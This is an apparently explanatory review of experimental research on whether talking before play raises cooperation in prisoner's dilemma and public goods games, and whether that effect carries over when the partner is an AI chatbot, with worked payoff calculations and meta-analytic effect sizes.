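# Does communication improve cooperation between people and AI agents in social dilemmas?

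## Social dilemmas, talk, and what it would mean for the finding to carry over

In a social dilemma, each person does better by defecting (looking after their own interest) whatever the others do. But everyone is worse off if they all defect than if they all cooperate. Fishing crews that share a stock of fish face this dilemma. Psychologists and economists have studied social dilemmas for decades using small games played for real money, and one of their most consistent findings is that people cooperate more when they can talk to each other before they choose. Whether the same happens when one of the players is an AI agent is a newer and much less settled question.

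The question has become practical because companies now use AI agents in roles that people used to fill. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, mention chatbots that work as negotiation counterparts, financial advisers and customer-service representatives. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, add software that allocates energy across power grids or coordinates traffic. Researchers have also only recently become able to test the question properly. Earlier machine partners could at most pick messages from a list written by a programmer, whereas a language model (an AI system that has learned from text and can converse freely) can haggle, promise and reassure. Anwar and Georgalos call the effect of communication "almost entirely untested" in strategic games between people and AI.

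*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, warns that groups of people and machines may behave quite differently from groups of people alone, so the finding may not carry over. Its example is a self-driving car that does well among other self-driving cars but struggles with human drivers who inch forward at an intersection.

### Two games

The prisoner's dilemma is the social dilemma for two players. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Anwar and Georgalos used these payoffs, in points worth eight pence each:

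| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30 for the player, 30 for the partner | 0 for the player, 37 for the partner |
| **Player defects** | 37 for the player, 0 for the partner | 17 for the player, 17 for the partner |

The four payoffs are conventionally labeled T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (37), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (30), P for the punishment of mutual defection (17) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S.

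If the partner cooperates, a player earns 37 by defecting and 30 by cooperating, a difference of 7 points. If the partner defects, the player earns 17 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Both players can work this out, and if both defect as a result, they get 17 each instead of the 30 each they would have earned by cooperating.

Defecting still earns more on average when a player is unsure what the partner will do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 30p points on average and defecting earns 37p + 17(1 − p), so defecting earns 17 − 10p more. That advantage falls from 17 points when the player is certain the partner will defect to 7 when the player is certain the partner will cooperate.

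The usual equivalent for groups is the public goods game. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes a version in which four players each start with 20 units of money and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and share it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 units. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20.

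Each unit put in the pot becomes 1.6 units for the group, but the person who contributed it gets back only a quarter of that, 0.4 units. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the unit, even though the group earns more when it is contributed. Any multiplier above one and below the number of players produces the same conflict. Mutzner and colleagues multiplied the pot by 1.5, and other researchers have doubled it.

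### One round or many

In a one-shot game, the players meet once, so neither can punish the other later for defecting. Mutual defection is then the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma (a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing just their own).

Cooperation can earn more than defection when the game is repeated. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another with the same partner. The full sequence of rounds with one partner is called a supergame, and it lasted five rounds on average. A partner who plays "grim trigger" cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the supergame. Cooperating with such a partner throughout earns 30 points in each of five expected rounds, or 150. Defecting from the start earns 37 once and then 17 in each of four further expected rounds, or 105. With these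 payoffs, cooperating with this partner earns at least as much as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20, or 35%.

The random ending matters because if both players know that round ten is the last, it is in effect a one-shot game and both should defect in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies back to round one.

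Mutual defection remains a stable outcome in the repeated game, because the best reply to a partner who always defects is still to defect. So the players have a good stable outcome and a bad one, and which they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Cooperating can be the better choice even for a player who thinks the partner will probably defect. If a player is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and thinks the partner will play one of the same two strategies, then with the numbers above grim trigger is better once the player puts the chance of a grim-trigger partner above about 27%.

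### What talk could change

Economists call messages cheap talk when sending them doesn't bind anyone or change the payoffs. For example, "I'll cooperate if you do" is cheap talk if the speaker can still defect. In many experiments, players can talk with each partner only before their first round together, which is called pre-play communication. In others, they can talk before every round.

In a repeated game, cheap talk can raise a player's expectations of the partner above the threshold at which cooperating is the better choice. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because a player who is certain what the partner will do still earns 7 points more by defecting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* says that "no amount of improved understanding or communication would help". According to the paper, a conditional commitment would help, meaning a device that makes one player cooperate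 if and only if the other does, but ordinary conversation doesn't provide one.

People still respond to talk in one-shot games. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, had villagers in northern Namibia play a public goods game once, in groups of four, with anonymous choices. Villagers who could not talk contributed an average of 3.31 of their 10 coins, while those who first discussed the game contributed 5.46. A theory based only on the players' own payoffs therefore omits something that matters to people when they talk to each other. It is an open question whether it also matters when the other party is a machine.

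### Reading the numbers

Researchers report such results in two ways. One is in percentage points, which measure the difference between two rates. For example, a rise from 40% to 60% is 20 percentage points. The Namibian villagers' extra 2.15 coins equal 21.5 percentage points of the amount they could give.

The standardised effect size, written d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals scatter around their average. It lets researchers compare results measured in different units, such as coins, tokens and cooperation rates. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Mutzner and colleagues took 5 tokens out of 100 as the smallest difference they cared about, which they calculated to be a d of about 0.24.

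But d depends on the standard deviation as much as on the difference. Anwar and Georgalos calculated, for each participant who played the AI, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated. The standard deviation of that share was 36 percentage points when players could not talk and 23 when they could talk before the first round. A 10-point difference would give a d of 0.28 with the larger standard deviation and 0.43 with the smaller. In a one-shot game, each person either cooperates or does not, so the standard deviation is close to 50 points whenever about half of them cooperate, and the same 10-point difference gives a d of only 0.2.

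A second problem is that studies measure cooperation differently. Some report how often the human cooperates, while others report joint cooperation, the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. Suppose a person cooperates in 80% of rounds. With an AI that always cooperates, joint cooperation is 80%. With another person who also cooperates in 80% of rounds, independently of the first, it is 64%. The human-AI pair looks 16 percentage points more cooperative, even though the person behaves the same way in both cases.

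### Three questions in one

"Does it carry over?" can mean at least three things, and a study that answers one of them may have nothing to offer on the others. The following cooperation rates are invented. They give the percentage of rounds in which a human participant cooperates:

| | No talk | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is a person** | 50 | 80 |
| **Partner is an AI** | 40 | 75 |

The bottom row is enough to tell whether talk raises cooperation with an AI, without any data on human pairs. Cooperation in that row rises from 40% without talk to 75% with it, a communication effect of 35 percentage points.

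Only the right-hand column is needed to tell whether, with talk, cooperation with an AI reaches the level found between people. It does not quite, at 75% against 80%. This difference is a partner effect, the gap between playing an AI and playing a person under the same rules on talk. A study that fails to detect a gap has not shown that the levels are equal, because a small or noisy study can miss a real one. To claim equality, researchers have to name a margin before the test and show that the gap lies inside it. Mutzner and colleagues used a margin of 5 tokens.

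A partner effect can also have two different causes. The AI may play or talk differently from a person, or people may treat a machine differently even when it behaves exactly as a person would. The second is called the machine penalty, meaning that people cooperate less when they know or believe that their partner is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding.

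Isolating the machine penalty requires some deception. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, put four people in every group and told some of them that their three partners were machines, so any drop in contributions had to come from that belief. Mutzner and colleagues instead used a bot that followed the same fixed rules whether they labelled it human or AI. Both methods are harder to use when participants can converse freely, because a person posing as a chatbot has to write like one and a chatbot posing as a person must not give itself away. Anwar and Georgalos openly compared a real chatbot with real participants, so their partner effect combines the machine penalty with the effect of the chatbot's own conduct.

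The most literal reading of "carry over" is that communication raises cooperation as much with an AI as with a person. Testing this takes all four cells. In the invented figures, talk adds 35 points with an AI and 30 with a person, and statisticians call the 5-point difference an interaction. Reading down the columns gives the same difference, because the AI trails the person by 10 points without talk and by 5 with it. Testing whether talk works as well with an AI therefore also tests whether talk narrows the gap between the two kinds of partner.

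Comparing the effect of talk with the AI to its effect between people requires the cell for two people who cannot talk. If that cell held 50 and the other three stayed the same, talk would have a larger effect with the AI than between people. At 45 the two effects would be equal, and at 30 talk would add 50 points between people, far more than with the AI.

Anwar and Georgalos ran three of the four cells. They left out human pairs without talk because earlier experiments had already established that talk helps people cooperate. They acknowledge that, as a result, "we cannot identify the interaction of the two dimensions", partner type and talk. Taking the missing figure from an earlier study is risky. They followed the design of Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment among people, which used the same payoffs but registered a player's choice as its opposite one time in ten. Anwar and Georgalos therefore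 compare effect sizes across the two studies, not levels of cooperation.

Even four cells may not settle the question, because the answer can depend on the unit. Suppose that people differ more in how they treat an AI (a standard deviation of 40 points) than in how they treat each other (30 points). The 35-point effect with the AI is then a d of 0.88 and the 30-point effect between people a d of 1.00, so the effect with the AI is larger in points but smaller in standard deviations. A ceiling can also limit the effect. Where people already cooperate 85% of the time without talking, talk can add at most 15 points, however well it works.

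Sampling error is also a problem, and it is larger for the difference between two communication effects than for either effect alone. With 54 participants in each cell, the number in three of the four treatments of Anwar and Georgalos, and a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points for a single communication effect and about 16 for the comparison of two. A study of that size could easily detect a 35-point increase in cooperation when people talk with an AI, but it could not show whether the increase is 5 points larger or 5 points smaller than with a person.

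## Experiments with people: how much talk raises cooperation

The effect of talking on cooperation depends on what people discuss, whether they do so face to face or by typing, and which game they play. It is large in many experiments but zero or negative in a few. The most recent estimate of the average effect is less than half of one that psychologists calculated in 2010, so the human benchmark for AI partners is still uncertain.

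### Talking about the game or about something else

In a classic experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), some groups could not talk, some could discuss the dilemma, and some had to talk about something irrelevant by estimating what share of a US state's population fell into each income bracket. Cooperation rose only in the groups that could discuss the dilemma, as Hoenow and Pourviseh recount in their review of the literature. This suggests that getting to know each other a little is not enough to make people cooperate more. Bouas and Komorita (1996) likewise found that cooperation did not rise when they had groups reach agreement on a topic that mattered to the members but had nothing to do with the game.

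Later results are less clear-cut. Kurzban (2001) found that computer messages unrelated to the game raised cooperation, and He, Offerman and van de Ven (2017) found an increase when participants could talk but could not make promises. Hoenow and Pourviseh also see a weakness in these designs, because participants already knew about the game when the experimenters told them not to discuss it, and the ban may have affected their behavior.

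In their own experiment in Namibia, they therefore had one set of villagers discuss farming with their group before telling them about the public goods game. These villagers later contributed 4.14 of their 10 coins, 0.83 more than those who had not talked. Talk about farming thus raised contributions by about 8 percentage points, compared with 21.5 for talk about the game. The 8-point figure is less certain than the number of villagers suggests, because the 72 people in each condition formed only 18 groups, and people who have just talked to each other may influence each other's choices.

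The 21.5 points are the effect of giving people the chance to talk about the game, which not everyone took. The experimenters moved out of earshot and didn't suggest a topic. When they asked afterwards, only 54% of the villagers in this condition said they had coordinated their decisions with their group.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied common-pool resources, where people take from a shared stock instead of paying into a pot. Hoenow and Pourviseh cite them among the researchers who attribute the effect of talk to the commitments people make while talking.

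### The average effect, and how widely it varies

A 1995 meta-analysis by Sally, which averaged the results of many experiments, found that talk raises cooperation. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes and found an average d of 1.01, which is large by the usual convention. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46). Talk also raised cooperation more in larger groups than in smaller ones.

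*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) reports two analyses of six decades of research. One uses only comparisons within an experiment, where the same researchers ran the game with and without talk. The paper's supplement lists 191 such comparisons from 76 studies, with an average effect size of d = 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.59).

The table converts these values of d into cooperation rates for a one-shot game in which each person either cooperates or defects. It assumes that the rate without communication is as far below 50% as the rate with communication is above it.

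| | d | Equivalent rise in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Balliet, all communication | 1.01 | 27% to 73% |
| Balliet, face to face | 1.21 | 24% to 76% |
| Balliet, written messages | 0.46 | 39% to 61% |
| Jin and colleagues, all communication | 0.46 | 39% to 61% |
| Jin and colleagues, punishment | 0.60 | 36% to 64% |

Talk therefore remains one of the most effective measures researchers have tried. Its average effect is roughly the same as that of rewarding cooperators (also a d of 0.46) and somewhat smaller than that of letting players punish each other. But it is far below the 2010 average. One likely reason is that Jin and colleagues included any experiment that compared a game with communication to one without, so they grouped free discussion around a table with a few restricted messages. Selective publication is less likely to explain the newer figure, since neither of their two tests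 found clear signs of it in the communication studies.

The spread of effects matters more than the average for anyone planning an experiment with an AI. The supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation* gives a 95% prediction interval of −0.69 to 1.62, meaning that the true effect in a new comparable experiment should fall in that range 95% of the time. If true effects follow a bell curve, this interval implies that talk would lower cooperation in about one experiment in five. A single study in which talk fails to help people cooperate with a chatbot would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots are the reason, because talk also fails to help in some experiments between people.

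Jin and colleagues also compared average cooperation across experiments, using 2,340 cooperation rates from almost 230,000 participants. After adjusting for other features of the experiments, they found that cooperation was higher in those with communication, by the equivalent of a rise from 43% to 57%. This is weaker evidence about the effect of talk than the comparisons within experiments, because experiments that allow talk may differ from the others in unrecorded ways.

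In comparisons across experiments, cooperation was clearly higher with two-way communication than with one-way messages, but not reliably higher with one-way messages than with no communication. A chatbot that replies is closer to two-way communication than a machine that only announces what it will do.

In 479 of the 2,340 cases, participants believed they had human partners, but the experimenters had decided the partners' moves. In another 153, participants played a computer or imagined a partner. When Jin and colleagues kept only the experiments with real human partners, communication was still associated with more cooperation.

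### Where the conflict is sharper

Some social dilemmas tempt people to defect more than others. Psychologists measure this with the K index. For a prisoner's dilemma, K = (R − P)/(T − S), which is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. K lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a sharper conflict between a player's own interest and the group's.

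With the payoffs in the previous section (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0), K is (30 − 17)/(37 − 0), or 0.35. An equivalent formula works for public goods games. In the Namibian game, which doubled the pot, each villager ended with 20 coins if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed. A lone free-rider ended with 25 and a lone contributor with 5. K is therefore (20 − 10)/(25 − 5), or 0.5.

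Talk appears to help more where the conflict is sharper. The supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation* reports that, in 79 of the comparisons within experiments, d fell by about 0.1 for each rise of 0.1 in K. By that estimate, d for talk should be about 0.15 higher in the prisoner's dilemma above than in the Namibian game. Part of the reason may be that people already cooperate more when the conflict is mild, which leaves less room for talk to raise cooperation. The pattern is uncertain, because in the comparison across experiments it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out imaginary and programmed partners.

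The payoffs still matter when researchers compare a result with an AI to a human benchmark from another study. If the games differ in K, some of the difference between the two effects may come from the payoffs rather than the type of partner.

### Typed messages are the fair benchmark for a chatbot

People communicate with a text chatbot in writing, so the fair comparison is with people who write to each other, not with people who talk face to face. In the table above, face-to-face talk raises cooperation by 52 percentage points and written messages raise it by about 22. If messages with a chatbot raised cooperation by 22 points, they would match the effect of written messages between people but fall 30 points short of face-to-face talk.

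Researchers commonly explain the gap by what typing leaves out, such as facial expressions, eye contact and tone of voice. Jensen and colleagues (2000) and Brosig, Weimann and Ockenfels (2003) tested several media between typing and talking in person, including phone and video calls. According to Hoenow and Pourviseh, cooperation generally rises with the richness of the medium. An AI system that speaks aloud should therefore be compared with people talking by phone.

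Wilson and Sell (1997) let group members send only a number, the amount each intended to contribute. These groups contributed less than groups that could not communicate. Chen and Komorita (1994) and Bochet, Page and Putterman (2006) also let players announce their intended contributions and found no benefit. Free-form written messages do raise cooperation on average, even though a typed promise can be false just as easily as an announced number. Wording, questions and replies must therefore add something that the number lacks.

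Written communication therefore includes both free chat and messages chosen from a menu of contribution levels, and the evidence suggests that the two have quite different effects. Experiments with a chatbot that can answer in its own words should be compared with experiments in which people chat freely.

### Talk in a repeated game with errors

When people play repeatedly, typed messages can raise cooperation much more than Balliet's average suggests. *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) studied communication in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Participants played seven supergames, each with a new partner and an 80% chance of another round after every round. Depending on the condition, they could not communicate, could communicate only before the first round of each supergame, or could communicate before every round.

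The experiment also introduced errors by having a computer turn each choice into a signal that was correct 90% of the time, and payoffs depended on the signal. Dvorak and Fehrler varied what players could observe to learn how communication works when players can't be sure what their partners have done, as in a cartel whose members may be cheating in secret. Under perfect monitoring, players knew the history of play for certain. Under imperfect public monitoring, both players saw the same noisy signals. Under imperfect private monitoring, each player's information could differ from the partner's.

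Errors make cooperation riskier even when players know what happened. A player who cooperates with a cooperator earns 30 points if the signal about the partner is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 27. The same calculation gives expected payoffs of T = 35, R = 27, P = 19 and S = 3.

Suppose again that a player is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and expects the partner to play one of the two. Over five expected rounds:

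- If the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating earns 5 × 27 = 135 points and defecting earns 35 + 4 × 19 = 111, so grim trigger is 24 points better.
- If the partner always defects, grim trigger earns 3 + 4 × 19 = 79 points and defecting earns 5 × 19 = 95, so grim trigger is 16 points worse.

Grim trigger is the better choice only if the player thinks there is more than a 40% chance that their partner is also playing it, because 0.4 × 24 = 0.6 × 16. Without errors, the threshold was about 27%. Participants in this experiment therefore needed more confidence in their partners before cooperation made sense, and few had it when they couldn't communicate.

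Anwar and Georgalos recalculated the cooperation rates from the original data, using the treatments in which both players saw the same signal:

| Communication | Share of choices that were cooperative |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Before the first round | 79% |
| Before every round | 90% |

Communication before the first round raised cooperation by 53 percentage points. The standard deviation of a percentage can't be much above 50 points, so the effect size (Cohen's d) is at least about 1.05, more than twice Balliet's average for written messages. One explanation is that repeated games, unlike one-shot games, have a threshold that a few messages can lift both players over.

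Chat also raised cooperation in other repeated games. Anwar and Georgalos cite Andres (2023), who found that chat before play raised cooperation by 48 or 57 points, depending on the sucker's payoff. They also cite Boczoń, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2025), who found that chat raised initial cooperation in a four-player dilemma from near zero to almost complete. A researcher who tests a chatbot in a repeated game should therefore expect an effect of around 50 points if the chatbot works as well as a person, rather than the 22 points that Balliet's average for written messages implies.

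Communication before every round added another 11 points, which is harder to explain. In theory, players can use talk in this game to agree to cooperate and to clear up what happened in earlier rounds. The second use matters a great deal under imperfect monitoring, where a partner who always cooperates has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of appearing to defect at least once in five rounds. A player who follows grim trigger will then stop cooperating, even though the partner never defected. Under perfect monitoring, there is no misunderstanding of this kind to clear up.

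Dvorak and Fehrler therefore say that talking before the first round is enough for high and stable cooperation under perfect monitoring. The extra 11 points seem to come from players who used later messages to fill gaps in their first agreement or to repair it after a defection. Using a statistical model, the researchers classified at least 94% of players who could communicate every round as lenient and forgiving in every version, and all of them under perfect monitoring. These players don't always punish a first defection, and they return to cooperation after punishing one.

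Balliet had found no reliable difference between experiments with talk before play and those with talk during it. That is compatible with the 11-point difference, which would be easy to miss among 45 effects from experiments that also differ in their payoffs, group sizes and forms of communication. Whether later messages help also depends on how often cooperation breaks down. They have little to repair when a partner rarely defects, which becomes important when the partner is an AI.

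### When talk fails

Talk does not always raise cooperation. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni had strangers make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. As in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, the players could reach either a good stable outcome or a bad one, so talk could have helped them coordinate on the good one. But some forms of communication did not make the good outcome more common, and some made it rarer.

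Cooperation even fell when the players could publicly make a binding commitment to an action, which is stronger than cheap talk. Anwar and Georgalos describe a related result from a 2013 paper by the same three economists: binding promises in a fixed format did not raise cooperation among strangers who could see only what the group as a whole had done.

These results narrow the claim that talk helps in repeated games. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, participants kept the same partner for a whole supergame, so both parties to an agreement could respond if it broke down. A public statement to a group of strangers gives nobody in particular a reason to keep to it. Unconditional binding promises may even do harm, because others can safely exploit a player who must cooperate whatever happens. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* recommends conditional commitment, which avoids this problem.

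The exceptions are also evidence that stronger commitments do not always work better. Free chat between two partners, which is not binding, has produced some of the largest recorded increases in cooperation, while binding public statements have lowered it. People would not necessarily cooperate more with an AI agent just because it could make credible promises.

### Students, strangers and small stakes

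Most of this evidence comes from short games in university laboratories, often with students and small sums of money. When experimenters decide at random who can talk, and keep the payoffs the same, a difference in cooperation comes from the talk. This is harder to establish in everyday life, where people who talk more may also trust each other more.

Comparing across experiments, Jin and colleagues found no reliable difference in cooperation between students and other people, or between laboratory and online experiments. Within experiments, real payoffs raised cooperation only slightly compared with hypothetical ones (d = 0.15). These findings concern the level of cooperation, so we can't tell from them whether talk has the same effect on students as on others, or whether it still works when a great deal of money is at stake.

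Talk also raised contributions in the Namibian experiment, where villagers earned an average of 97 Namibian dollars (about 7 US dollars), more than a typical day's wage in the area. The effect is therefore not confined to students playing for small sums. But a day's wage is still a small loss compared with a failed business deal or an exhausted fishery.

The larger difference between the laboratory and ordinary life may be how well people know each other. Laboratory participants are usually strangers. The villagers in Hoenow and Pourviseh's study described only 15 of 645 relationships with fellow group members as being with strangers, and most of the rest were with friends or family. Both kinds of talk helped mainly where group members were not already close. Ghate, Ghate and Ostrom (2013) studied communities where people trusted each other and argued that talk was not needed there to raise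 cooperation. Results from strangers may therefore overstate how much talking helps people who have known each other for a long time.

Laboratory games also remove most of the consequences of breaking a promise. The Namibian villagers contributed anonymously, so the experiment shows that talk can raise cooperation even when liars face no risk of discovery. It can't show how much larger or smaller the effect would be in a village where neighbours see who kept their word and remember it.

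## Why talk works between people, and what each explanation predicts for a machine

Talk raised contributions among the Namibian villagers even though they played only once. Standard game theory predicts that cheap talk will have no effect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting pays more whatever the players said beforehand.

Economists and psychologists have several explanations for why talk increases cooperation, and these differ in what they require of the partner. If talk works because each player learns what the other will do, the partner only needs to send believable messages. If it works through guilt, the partner must be someone the player can feel bad about letting down. Experiments among people can rarely separate these two explanations because a human partner meets both conditions, but a machine may meet only one.

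### Choosing between two stable outcomes

Talk has a more obvious use in a repeated game. With the payoffs used so far (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0), defecting against a grim-trigger partner gains 7 points now (T − R) but loses 13 points (R − P) in every later round. If the chance of another round is δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when 13δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, or δ ≥ 0.35. At δ = 0.8, the player can expect four more rounds, so defecting would gain 7 points and lose an expected 52.

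Players can also sustain cooperation without punishing every defection. Anwar and Georgalos calculate that when δ is at least about 0.57, players have a stable strategy in which they look only at the last round and forgive a partner's defection 10 times in 17.

These conditions assume that a player knows the partner's strategy, but before the first round the player has to guess it. The table shows a player's expected points over a whole supergame at δ = 0.8, if each player either follows grim trigger or always defects.

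| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays grim trigger** | 150 | 68 |
| **Player always defects** | 105 | 85 |

Let p be the probability that the player gives to the partner playing grim trigger. Grim trigger then earns 150p + 68(1 − p) on average, and always defecting earns 105p + 85(1 − p). Grim trigger is better when 45p > 17(1 − p), which means p > 17/62, or about 0.27. (In points per round, the same fraction is 3.4/12.4.)

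A player who sees a 20% chance that their partner will play grim trigger expects 84.4 points from playing it too and 89 from always defecting, so they defect. If a short chat raises that estimate to 40%, they expect 100.8 points from grim trigger and 93 from always defecting, so they cooperate, even though they are as selfish as before.

The sucker's payoff, S, affects the threshold, although it does not appear in the 0.35 condition. If S were −20 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 27% to 45%. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) builds a theory on this point. In this theory, talk reduces a player's doubt about the partner but does not remove it, so players who can talk cooperate more but still worry about being the only one cooperating. The paper's laboratory data support the theory.

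Talk also has to be far more convincing when the game may end soon. With the payoffs above, the threshold rises to 74% at δ = 0.5 and to 100% at δ = 0.35. Results from the four-player dilemma fit this pattern. Chat raised cooperation from near zero to almost complete when the chance of another round was 75%. When the chance was 50%, the lowest value at which cooperation could be stable in that game, players found it hard to coordinate even after chatting, according to *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021).

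The table above has the structure of a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and anyone who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. *Communication in Games*, Agranov's review of experiments, reports that letting one player announce an intended choice, with no other words allowed, is highly effective at getting both players to the better outcome in this game. The same announcement has little or no effect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is the only one of the two games in which a player's best choice depends on what the partner will do, so this is good evidence that coordination is part of the explanation.

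The main objection is that players have no reason to believe such an announcement, because someone who plans to defect throughout would also promise to cooperate. That player earns 105 points if the partner plays grim trigger and only 85 if the partner defects. Agranov notes that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which players ignore all messages. One reply is that a player who expects the partner to believe the promise earns even more, 150 points, by keeping it.

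Talk could even weaken the threat that keeps cooperation stable. Two players stuck in mutual defection would both gain by agreeing to start again, and a player who foresees this has less to fear from defecting. Anwar and Georgalos note, however, that their payoffs allow equilibria that survive such renegotiation. Group size is another difficulty for the coordination explanation. Agreeing on what everyone will do should be harder in a larger group, but Balliet found that talk helps larger groups more, and nobody has yet established why.

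The coordination explanation gives the most reason to expect that talk will work with a machine, because its calculation doesn't involve the partner's feelings. Anwar and Georgalos say that the AI's stated intentions must be informative about what it then does, and that the human must find its messages credible. If both conditions hold, talk should raise cooperation in a repeated game about as much as it does between people. But if people already think an AI is much more than 27% likely to cooperate, they have reason to cooperate without talking, so talk should raise cooperation less.

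### How a conscience changes the one-shot game

In a one-shot dilemma, a player who cares only about points does better by defecting, whatever they expect the other player to do. But many people are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate as long as others do. *Leading by Words* (Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser, 2009) points out that a change in preferences can turn a dilemma into a coordination game, where talk may be far more effective.

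Suppose that defecting on a cooperator feels as bad to a player as losing g points. If the partner is certain to cooperate, the player prefers to cooperate when g is more than 7. If the partner cooperates with probability p, defecting earns an average of 17 − 10p more points than cooperating, but the bad feeling is equivalent to losing gp points on average. The player therefore prefers to cooperate when p > 17/(10 + g). A player with a g of 24 must be more than 50% sure that the partner will cooperate, and a player with a g of 10 must be more than 85% sure.

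Talk can therefore coordinate players in a one-shot game too, but only those who dislike exploiting a cooperator. If people feel less guilt towards machines, as some experiments suggest, the same reassurance will persuade fewer people when it comes from a machine. Someone whose g is 24 towards a person and 10 towards a machine would cooperate if they were 50% sure that a person would, but would need to be 85% sure of a machine. If their g towards machines were below 7, no message could persuade them. In the repeated game, even a player who feels no guilt needs to be only 27% sure. Talk with a machine should therefore work better in repeated games than in one-shot games.

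The psychological explanations differ mainly in where this reluctance to defect comes from.

### Guilt about letting someone down

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, propose that people feel guilty when they let others down, and feel guiltier the more they think the others were counting on them. They tested this in a one-shot trust game. Player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or go in and let player B choose. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays A $12 unless it lands on one. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B rolled the die.

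Suppose B thinks A expects B to roll with probability τ. Rolling gives A $10 on average, so A expects 10τ dollars, and B disappoints A by that amount by not rolling. If γ is B's sensitivity to guilt, rolling is worth 10 to B and not rolling is worth 14 − 10γτ, so B rolls when γτ is more than 0.4. A promise can change B's choice by raising τ, because if A believes the promise and B knows it, breaking it would disappoint A more.

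When B players could send A a written message, 67% of them chose to roll, compared with 44% when they could not. The share of pairs in which A went in and B chose to roll rose from 20% to 50%. Messages from A to B made no significant difference. Charness and Dufwenberg also asked B players to guess how likely A players thought a roll was. The average guess rose from 46% without messages to 64% with messages from B. By the formula, that increase would change the choice of anyone with a γ between about 0.63 and 0.87.

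They repeated the experiment with $7 for staying out, which made going in less attractive, and messages again raised the share of B players who rolled, from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of B players who promised to roll chose to do so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but did not.

People might keep promises because an experimenter is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the original experiment, designed to rule this out. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

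A more serious problem is that the choices may cause the beliefs. Someone who has decided to roll may assume that others expected it, and Charness and Dufwenberg accept that their design can't rule this out. Promises may also come mostly from people who were going to cooperate anyway.

The guilt explanation gives little reason to expect talk to work in a one-shot game with an AI. People may think that a chatbot has no expectations, which makes τ zero. Or they may think that it forecasts their choice but can't be disappointed, which makes τ positive but γ close to zero. Talk should have more effect if the AI's winnings go to a person, because a player who defects would then be letting that person down.

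### Dislike of breaking one's word

People may also keep promises simply because they dislike breaking them. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. He had 192 students exchange messages with a new partner in each of eight rounds, and 79% of their messages contained a promise to roll. A computer then picked one student in each pair to make B's choice from the trust game, with euros instead of dollars.

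Before the choice, the computer gave half of these deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, which they did 96% of the time. The partners did not know whether they had been switched, so a partner who had received a promise had the same reason to expect a roll either way. The table shows the results for deciders who had promised to roll. Beliefs run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the decider thought the partner was confident of a roll.

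| Decider's partner | Average belief | Decider chose to roll |
|---|---|---|
| The person the decider had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new partner with no promise from anyone | 0.62 | 52% |

The second rate, with a new partner, was 19 percentage points lower than the first, although the beliefs did not differ significantly. If people kept promises only to avoid disappointing others, the two rates would have been about the same. Deciders also knew that a new partner who had received a promise from someone else expected more than one who had received none, yet they were only 2 points more likely to roll for the partner who had received a promise. Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping their word.

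But people may feel responsible only for expectations they raised themselves. They would then feel less guilty about disappointing a new partner, even if they had no separate dislike of breaking promises. After Vanberg accounted for promises, people's beliefs about what their partner expected still strongly predicted their choices, although he notes that this could again be because beliefs follow from choices.

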